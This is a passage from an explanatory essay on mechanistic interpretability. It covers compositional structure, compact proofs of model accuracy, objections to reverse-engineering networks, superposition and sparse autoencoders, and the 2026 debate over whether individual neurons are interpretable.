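Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, also has trouble learning parity. A network that computes the parity of 15 of the bits and ignores the last one is right exactly half the time, which is no better than guessing. Training therefore gets almost no signal that the network is close to the answer, and the problem gets much worse as the number of bits grows.

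### Why composite mappings may be common

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) made the classic argument that complex systems tend to have parts within parts. He compared two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart if he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1).

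Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Hora completes about nine in ten of the assemblies he starts, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.9. Tempus completes only about 4 in 100,000, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004. Simon put Hora's advantage at about 4,000 to 1. (Counting every part that each man has to put in place gives a ratio closer to 2,000 to 1, which doesn't affect the point.)

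Simon called systems of this kind *nearly decomposable* because the parts of each subsystem interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently, so people can study it separately. His watchmaker parable explains why systems that grow by joining stable pieces have this structure, but gradient descent doesn't join stable pieces. It adjusts all the weights together and doesn't start again from nothing after a setback. Researchers therefore need to measure whether trained networks are nearly decomposable.

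*Depth-separation theorems* give a mathematical reason to expect layers. They compare how many neurons deep and shallow networks need for the same function. If both inputs of the XOR gate receive the same number x, its output is a tent, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. Feeding that output into a second copy of the gate gives two tents side by side, and each further copy doubles the number. Ten copies, with 20 neurons in total, produce 512 tents made of 1,024 straight segments. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 neurons for the same curve, because each ReLU neuron can add only one bend. Matus Telgarsky proved a general version in 2016. For every k, a network with on the order of k layers needs a number of neurons exponential in k to approximate certain narrow networks with on the order of k³ layers.

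Tomaso Poggio, who studies learning in brains and machines at MIT, has a related idea called *compositional sparsity*. A function has this property if it consists of simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables, as the parity tree does. In 2017, Poggio and colleagues compared the network sizes that guarantee a given accuracy. For a function of n variables with smoothness m and an allowed error of ε, a shallow network needs on the order of (1/ε)^(n/m) neurons for the guarantee. If the function is a tree of two-variable functions, a deep network with a matching structure needs on the order of (n − 1) × (1/ε)^(2/m). With 16 variables, m = 1 and an error of 0.1, the shallow network needs 10¹⁶ neurons and the deep network needs 1,500, ignoring constant factors.

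Poggio and Maia Fraser later argued that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, because an efficient program consists of a manageable number of small steps. If so, composite mappings are very common, but being composite guarantees very little about whether a person can understand the mapping, because a program can have a billion small steps without any of them having a role that a person could describe.

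These theorems are about which networks exist. They don't show that training finds the layered one, and for parity, training often fails to find it.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to measure whether knowing a network's mechanism shortens its description. Their proofs are computations on a network's weights that guarantee a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation. The gap between the guaranteed accuracy and the true accuracy indicates how much the explanation leaves out.

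They tested this on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Each reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. The main component is an attention head, which gives each position in the input a weight and passes on a weighted mixture of the information there. They found that these heads give a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number and then copy the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest usually dominates the output.

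The networks are right 99.92 percent of the time on average. Proving this by running every input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that treats the attention weights, the copying and a direct path around the head separately only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, because the network must be right on a longer mixture if it is right on all the simpler sequences that correspond to it. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.3 percent accuracy on average. Proofs that rely on the whole account of the mechanism take only about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guarantees only 70.2 percent. Others that take a similar number of operations guarantee about 30 percent or almost nothing.

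The guarantees fall because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover. This is like an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful values possible. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. But when Gross and colleagues separately simplified the four matrices that determine the attention weights, small errors compounded. The worst-case combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They identified this compounding as a key obstacle, and it is likely to be worse in networks with many layers.

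Those transformers lacked the layers of ReLU neurons that transformers usually contain. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied such a layer, with 512 neurons, in networks that add numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described what enters and leaves this layer and had checked their description by running every input. Yip and colleagues worked out what happens inside. Each neuron contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and these areas add up to approximately the integral that the network needs for its answer. This let them bound the layer's error for all inputs without running them. The bound was loose but still informative, at 48 to 70 percent of the size of the correct result, while the actual error was 3 to 5 percent.

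Proofs can also help choose between rival explanations, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 possible rearrangements, which give 14,400 pairs. According to an earlier account, each neuron responds in the same way to certain families of rearrangements. When Wu and colleagues turned that account into a proof, the guaranteed minimum accuracy was 0 percent for every network. A proof based on their own more detailed account guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds to run every pair.

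For about half the networks, even the new account yielded no guarantee. Many of these networks turned out to differ from it, for instance because they lacked some of the neurons it requires. The interventions that earlier researchers had used to support the older account were less informative, because they gave similar results on a network for which that account could not be true. Wu and colleagues also warned that a poor guarantee does not necessarily mean the explanation is wrong, since an investigator may have lost information in turning a sound explanation into a proof.

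Knowing a mechanism can shorten a proof, but the shorter proof usually gives a much looser bound. So far, this has worked only for networks small enough that researchers could have tried every input anyway.

ARC's *AlgZoo* sets a looser standard, requiring an estimate of the network's accuracy instead of a guarantee. The estimate must come from the structure of the weights and be at least as precise as one from testing random inputs with the same amount of computation. ARC's researchers met this standard for a 10-parameter network that finds the second-largest of two numbers. With a handful of operations they estimated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of random samples. They believe they more or less understand a 32-parameter network for three numbers, but they have not yet met the standard for a 432-parameter network for ten numbers. They know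 what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do (one holds the largest number up to the step before last, for example), but most of the other 11 are densely connected, and the researchers can't turn what they know into a competitive estimate of accuracy.

### Functional decomposition

The philosophers Kästner and Crook, of the University of Bayreuth, argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that this work is worthwhile. They describe most research on explaining AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy. Researchers match a method to a situation, such as telling a rejected applicant what to change, and each method answers a narrow question. Kästner and Crook accept that this is often enough, but they argue that no collection of such answers shows how the whole system works, and that people need to know this to anticipate its behaviour in new situations.

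Kästner and Crook take their alternative from biology. Biologists explain an organism by breaking an ability down into simpler functions (decomposition), finding which part performs each one (localisation), and putting the parts back together to see whether the ability returns (recomposition). Kästner and Crook find all three steps in the research on InceptionV1's curve detectors. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could summarise it in a few sentences: early filters build lines and rough curves, and these combine into full curves. The researchers carried out the recomposition by building a replacement for the circuit by hand.

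Kästner and Crook also give an example in which knowledge of a part explains a failure. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on it. A heatmap could show that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it over the fruit. Researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both a picture of a thing and its written name, and anyone who knows about those neurons would expect labels to cause errors. Kästner and Crook overstate their case when they say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed the weakness, since a tester who thought of sticking labels on objects would have found it quickly. But knowing about the neurons gives testers a reason to try this.

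This is a good argument for wanting a functional decomposition, but it can't show that every network has one. Kästner and Crook offer some reasons for optimism. Researchers have complete access to a network's weights and can repeat any experiment on it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They also cite a principle from Cao and Yamins, which implies that systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should converge on similar functions. If so, findings about one language model might carry over to another.

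### Lillicrap and Kording's objection

A trained network might have no compact description apart from the data and procedure that produced it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start by noting that a programmer can define and train an image classifier in fewer than 100 lines of code. Nobody understands the millions of weights that result, even though practitioners understand the code.

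Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player needs only three rules to never lose. For Go, nobody knows a compact set of rules for judging a position, and any short list leaves out rules that still matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording think that recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. A person knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often carry them, and that a famous song mentions red ones, and these facts don't follow from any general principle. They add that researchers can't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people can't make sense of even the compressed versions. They recommend studying the architecture, the learning rule and the objective instead.

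Some networks have compact descriptions, even when training begins with memorisation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses *grokking*, in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. The network's internal complexity typically falls at the same time, as if a short rule had replaced a list. But the best-understood examples of grokking involve tasks such as modular arithmetic, and Lillicrap and Kording had already accepted that compact models are possible where the world is simple.

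The 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained provide a stronger argument against the advice to study the learning rule. All of them came from the same code and task, but the detailed account of the mechanism fitted only about half. Even someone who knew the training recipe perfectly could not have told which half a given network belonged to.

A description of a network may also not have to include everything the network stores. A library's catalogue may be impossible to compress, yet the way people look up a book in it is easy to explain. If a network stores thousands of unrelated facts about balloons and dogs but retrieves and combines them in a regular way, people could understand the retrieval without knowing every fact. Kästner and Crook similarly say that patterns recur within a network and that a useful explanation need not go down to every parameter. This reply depends on whether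 the machinery can be separated from the facts, which is an empirical question. In a network that plays Go, they may not be separable, because judging a position is itself the difficult part.

Lillicrap and Kording also proposed testing an intermediate language for networks by whether it lets people write a powerful image classifier or Go program directly, without training it. Researchers have passed small versions of this test. They built the curve circuit by hand, and ARC's researchers used what they learned from the 32-parameter network to build a network that is right 99.99 percent of the time, compared with 98.5 percent for the trained one. Nobody has done this for a whole image classifier, let alone a language model, but Lillicrap and Kording left open the possibility that people will one day understand a network trained on ImageNet.

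### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object that neural networks are complex systems in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty.

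Simon had accepted the premise about complex systems without drawing their conclusion. He wrote that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist", because working out the behaviour of a whole from its parts can be very hard even when the parts fully determine it. But he thought such systems usually have levels, and people can understand each level in its own terms. Meteorologists ignore molecules but use fronts and storm cells, which are intermediate parts. Similarly, a pattern of activity across many neurons that represents honesty is a direction in activation space, which is what Olah and colleagues mean by a feature. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the parts should be and whether anyone needs to trace the connections between them.

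Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models, whose weights take up terabytes, are too large for anyone to reduce their behaviour to a paragraph that a person can hold in mind. They doubt this could be done, and say that if it could, a much smaller model would probably have done the same job. For small networks, this inference is sound and doesn't weaken the case for intermediate parts, since ARC's researchers built better networks once they understood the trained ones. For large models, the demand for a single paragraph is too strict. Engineers can find and fix a fault in one component of an operating system without holding the whole system in mind. However, they can do this because the components have clear boundaries, which a trained network may lack.

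The argument about rare cases is harder to answer. A simplified explanation leaves out exceptions, but many of a model's parameters may exist to handle exceptions, and dangerous failures are often exceptional. The compact proofs support this concern. Their guarantees weakened sharply as the explanations became simpler, even for networks that only had to pick the largest of four numbers. Testing a model on samples has the same weakness, since a sample of a thousand inputs will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a million. ARC's method for random networks handled rare events better than sampling, and sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect, with less than 30 percent error in its estimates. This is evidence that reading the weights can reveal rare events, but nobody has yet done it for a trained network of any size.

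The rest of their case is the field's track record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and the components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In 2025, DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott also count the failure of saliency maps in the randomisation tests. Those maps are a form of input attribution, so their failure is not evidence about whether networks have parts, and later researchers disputed the tests. The results on Chinchilla and sparse autoencoders are more serious, because they concern attempts to find parts in large models. The parts researchers found were incomplete or not very useful for a particular job. This could be because networks have no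 clean parts or because the methods look for the wrong ones.

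## What the parts are: neurons or learned features

Neurons are the obvious parts to study, because a network is already divided into them and anyone can record what makes each one fire. Between 2020 and 2023, however, most researchers switched from neurons to *learned features*, which a second network extracts from the original network's activations. In October 2026, one of the people who had made the case against neurons argued that he had been wrong, so the choice of unit is in dispute again.

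### The case against neurons

The best-known evidence was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons like these make a computation hard to trace, because a strong weight from the cat-and-car neuron to a later neuron could mean that the later neuron responds to cats, cars or both.

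In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out the explanation that most of the field adopted. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as its own direction across many neurons. These directions overlap, which works if the features are *sparse*, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

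Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, have to store three features. Feature A gets the direction (1, 0), B gets (−0.5, 0.87) and C gets (−0.5, −0.87), so the directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
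| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a single feature perfectly and two simultaneous features at half strength, but all three together cancel out. If each feature occurs independently in 1 percent of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000, so the network can represent a third feature with only rare errors. Neuron 1 responds to all three features and has no simple label. Large layers can represent far more features because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

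*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that although superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, if two neurons store two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features and the directions are orthogonal.

Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemantic neurons when they tried to prevent superposition by training networks in which only one neuron could fire at a time. The neurons were still hard to interpret, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose four features are equally common, exactly one is present at a time, and each predicts a different next word. The network has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to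 the right word. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network can give the right word a probability of 1 when A is present and ⅓ otherwise, for a loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the right word always gets a probability of ½, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The second loss is lower, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

This persuaded them that redesigning the network would not solve the problem. Anthropic had earlier replaced each neuron's activation function with a softmax linear unit. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes how blinded raters could then make sense of substantially more neurons, with little or no loss in performance. But the change may also have hidden other features.

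In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata recalls two ratings from 2023 that seemed to rule out neurons as the interpretable parts of a network. Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable.

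### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, an investigator has to find those directions. Bricken and colleagues looked for them in a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, using a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions from examples.

They began by recording the layer's 512 activations, x, for 8 billion pieces of text. The autoencoder's first half, the *encoder*, turns each x into a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

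fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)ᵢ

Here W is a table of learned weights, and b and c are learned constants. The ReLU sets most strengths to zero. The other half, the *decoder*, rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each direction dᵢ is a unit vector of 512 numbers. The dictionary can have many more directions than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 and studied one with 4,096 most closely.

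Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance between x and x̂ penalises bad reconstructions, and the sum penalises using many features at once. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two. Without the second penalty, the problem would have no unique solution, because 512 numbers can be written as a weighted sum of 4,096 directions in infinitely many ways. The penalty narrows these down by favouring sums with few terms. Some features stop firing altogether during training, so Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to match activations that the dictionary was reconstructing badly.

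Researchers deliberately chose autoencoders over stronger algorithms for finding features, because a strong enough algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot read. An autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers.

After training, an investigator labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. Bricken and colleagues then checked how features affect the network's predictions. A feature for Korean text, for example, should make Korean words more likely to come next. This is a fair check because the training loss doesn't depend on how the rest of the network uses the activations.

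The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If only one feature is present, with true strength a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate for a feature of strength 1 is 0.9. Many later versions drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the largest strengths, such as 32, and set the rest to zero.

Anthropic later applied the method to a much larger model and found features for famous people and places, sarcasm, errors in code, and deception. Turning some of these up or down changed the model's output in the expected way. Bricken and colleagues had left open whether networks are actually made of such features or the features are only a convenient description, and a good deal of later work suggested they are only a convenient description.

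### What went wrong with learned features

Larger dictionaries *split* features, so a single feature in one dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a dictionary eight times the size. The method doesn't determine which size is right, so whether the network has one feature for dogs or a hundred features for breeds depends partly on the dictionary size the investigator picked.

Features can also *absorb* one another, because the loss penalizes the sum of their strengths. Suppose the network represents "begins with s" and "is the word *short*" as two directions at right angles, and both have strength 1 when the text contains *short*. Using two dictionary entries adds 2λ to the penalty. A single entry halfway between them rebuilds the same activations with a strength of 1.41, which adds only 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn a combined entry for *short*, and its "begins with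 s" feature fires for other words that begin with s but not for *short*. An investigator would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the first letter of *short*.

Dictionaries also leave out part of the activations, and the usual measure understates how much this matters. Suppose a language model's loss is 2.0 normally, 8.0 with a layer's activations set to zero, and 2.3 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in their place. The reconstruction has recovered 95 percent of the 6.0 difference, but a model with a loss of 2.3 may be far weaker than one with a loss of 2.0, because late improvements in loss take a great deal of training. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4, run on reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

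The most awkward result came from a test like the one that Adebayo and colleagues had used on heatmaps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were random. They used the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared several versions of each model:

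- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread
- the same, but keeping the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for each word or word fragment (*token*) at the input
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which each token got fresh random numbers every time it appeared

A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks fitted the explanation. The researchers tested 100 features from each autoencoder this way. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores separated trained from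 random single-layer networks.

So a high score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. The result doesn't show that the features of trained networks are worthless, though, because they differed from those of random networks in a way the scores didn't measure. Features in random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks fired on an increasing variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen this sparseness. An autoencoder could then recover the words and produce sensible features that don't depend on the network's training.

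None of this would matter much if learned features were the best tool for some practical job. The obvious alternative is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. To detect harmful requests, for instance, a researcher trains the probe on labelled examples of harmful and harmless ones. The survey *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that feature dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods at such work. It adds that different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and that features were often vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God", for example, might fire on any awe-inspiring text.

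DeepMind's researchers had already given sparse autoencoders lower priority after a disappointing comparison of this kind. In late 2025 its interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, changed its main goal from completely reverse engineering networks to solving practical safety problems on which it could measure progress, trying the simplest method first.

### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

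Cammarata drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same disappointments. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, but he now thinks the field went wrong there. In his view, the neurons were mostly fine, and researchers spent years building substitutes for them.

He looked again at the pictures that most excite the cat-and-car neuron, this time for a single thing they might have in common, and proposed a V shape, the outline of a cat's pointed face and of a car seen from the front at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables, and rounded shapes inhibit it. *I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, quotes his claim that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, which detect a pose or outline across cars, dogs and other objects.

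The flames and pool tables are better evidence for the V shape than the cats and cars are, because people can usually find something in common between any two things. Unlike the description "cat faces or car fronts", "V shape" gives a reason to expect flames and pool tables. It may still be an incomplete description. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. If a cat's face excites the neuron much more than a plain V of the same size does, the neuron has also learned something about cats.

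Cammarata also disputes the standard example of superposition, in which a car detector in the same network spreads its output across several dog neurons. He says no later neuron recovers the car signal from those neurons.

His more substantial evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When he and his colleagues first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and tools that made the neurons look harder to interpret than they were. He then trained a version of the same size on the same images, with modern changes that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. He judges 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

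He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that neurons in the smaller networks covered coarser categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons led to superposition, the neurons in small networks should have responded to mixtures of unrelated things instead. The finer categories in larger networks resemble the splitting of features in larger dictionaries, except that here the network's own size determines how fine the categories are.

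The calculation with four features and one neuron is compatible with this result. Training favoured a neuron that fires for two features, but pairing A with B was no better than pairing it with C or D, because the features had nothing in common. Real features do have things in common, so one neuron can detect two kinds of car with mostly the same incoming weights, whereas a neuron for sports cars and violins needs separate weights for each. A network with too few neurons therefore benefits from merging related features first.

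### What happens in language models

Cammarata's estimates for language models attracted the most attention. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he and his colleagues at Goodfire estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron *poles* have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

Poles come from the way neurons work in most current language models. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, the *gate* and the *up* value. It passes the gate through a curve called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers close to zero, and multiplies the result by the up value:

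activation = SiLU(gate) × up

With a gate of 3, the activation is about 5.7 if the up value is 2 and about −5.7 if it is −2. With a gate of −3, the activation is close to zero for either up value. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the *residual stream*, the running total at each position in the text that every layer reads from and adds to. A strongly negative activation therefore has the opposite effect from a strongly positive one, and the two can occur in quite different texts. These two ends of the neuron's range are its poles.

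Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. A neuron counts as two clean poles even if its positive pole responds to one topic and its negative pole to an unrelated one. If every neuron used both poles and the two were independent, 90 percent clean poles would mean that about 81 percent of neurons had two clean poles. There is a reason to count poles, since later layers can distinguish the two responses by the sign of the activation, but the figure does not mean that 90 percent of neurons have a single meaning.

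The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Another responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people close to him. Cammarata says that counting weak activations mostly adds related jobs rather than revealing arbitrary mixtures. In the small samples he examined more closely, he puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures nearer 97 percent if only strong activations count. The auditing tool also made mistakes in the other direction. Because it looked only at the text before each activation, it recorded unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron where the neuron was often responding to "boat" coming next.

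He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron starts responding to something related to what it already detects, then to something related to that. One neuron started with the letters "iy", went on to "diy" and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call it polysemantic. Another neuron, in a frontier model, fired for "pr" but also for strings of encoded characters in web addresses and for some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr" in them.

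The two explanations make different predictions. Under superposition, a network can combine almost any two features as long as they rarely occur at the same time, so an investigator learns almost nothing from seeing which ones are combined. Under recursive generalization, every combination has a history that an investigator could trace through copies of the network saved during training. Cammarata says he has seen this growth everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1. However, he chose those neurons himself, and a random sample would be more convincing.

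As *I Can See Everything* points out, the 90 percent and the 1.7 percent from 2023 aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7 percent, and now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons have one main meaning. With a sample of that size, the sampling error should be no more than about four percentage points. But the test was stricter in 2023, when an explanation had to predict a neuron's activations. "One main meaning" is a judgment about what the activating texts have in common. Part of the gain must come from better tools and part from the easier test, but the two figures alone don't show how much comes from each.

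### Tests of the new descriptions

Cammarata wrote that he had found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and that a companion paper would go into more detail. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published that paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on November 10, 2026. Its experiments use a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but they are more careful than the essay because they test what neurons do in the network as well as what the activating texts look like.

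Strong neuron activations seem to matter more than the thousands of weak ones. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations to zero each time the model ran, and its loss rose by 2.9 percent. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were in the top 3 percent or the bottom 3 percent of their range. This supports Cammarata's practice of focusing on strong activations. A small rise in average loss could still hide a large loss of ability on rare inputs, as it can with autoencoders.

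Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron and which later neurons used its output, across many texts, to find out how many roles it has. They grouped texts with similar connections and called each group a *mode*. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming share of their effect. One neuron with a main mode for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Connections define a role better than similarity between texts does, because they show how the network uses the neuron, whether or not a person can see a resemblance. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

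They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- A language model that read only the description could tell passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- When the experimenters switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, they repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
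- The agents could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 percent figure is the least impressive of these, since random text rarely relates to Colorado and even a rough description would rule most of it out. The 73 percent figure is much more informative and comes from a test closer to the one neurons failed in 2023, although it covers only strong activations.

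testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objected that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. People want to interpret models largely in order to anticipate odd behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a neuron that has one clear job in ordinary prose may do something else elsewhere. The reply asks for tests on nonsense text, on attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, on the system prompts that companies give their models, and on puzzles whose rules appear only in the prompt. It also proposes a minimum standard: an explanation of a model's behaviour should tell an investigator more than reading the prompt would.

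IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda called the essay interesting but not a significant update on the overall state of interpretability. He said that it defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and he thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic. The "do it yourself" neuron illustrates his objection. Knowing how it came to respond to both "iy" and "do it yourself" helps explain the combination, but an investigator still has to find out which one activated it on a given text. Polysemantic neurons create this same difficulty for anyone tracing a circuit. The modes reduce it, because the investigator can often tell from the earlier neurons which job is active, but this takes more work than reading a label.

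### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, November 23, 2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid some of this argument by looking at a neuron's output. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, whatever makes it fire. They worked out which words each list makes more likely, and tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' output to other layers.

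In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes "John" for both a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. This connection is hard to guess from the topics, and an automated description of what activates the neuron didn't identify it. The neuron promotes "John" through negative activations, so an investigator who examined only positive ones would have missed the effect.

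They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers, so one set of labels can serve for much of the network. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so facts are spread out. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

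Whether "John" counts as one job is still debatable. The evangelist and the program share only a name, so someone interested in what the model knows about the Gospels would count two jobs, while someone interested in which word comes next would count one. Looking at outputs gives a definite answer to a narrower question, but it can't show why the neuron fired, which a full account of a circuit also needs.

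### Where superposition may remain

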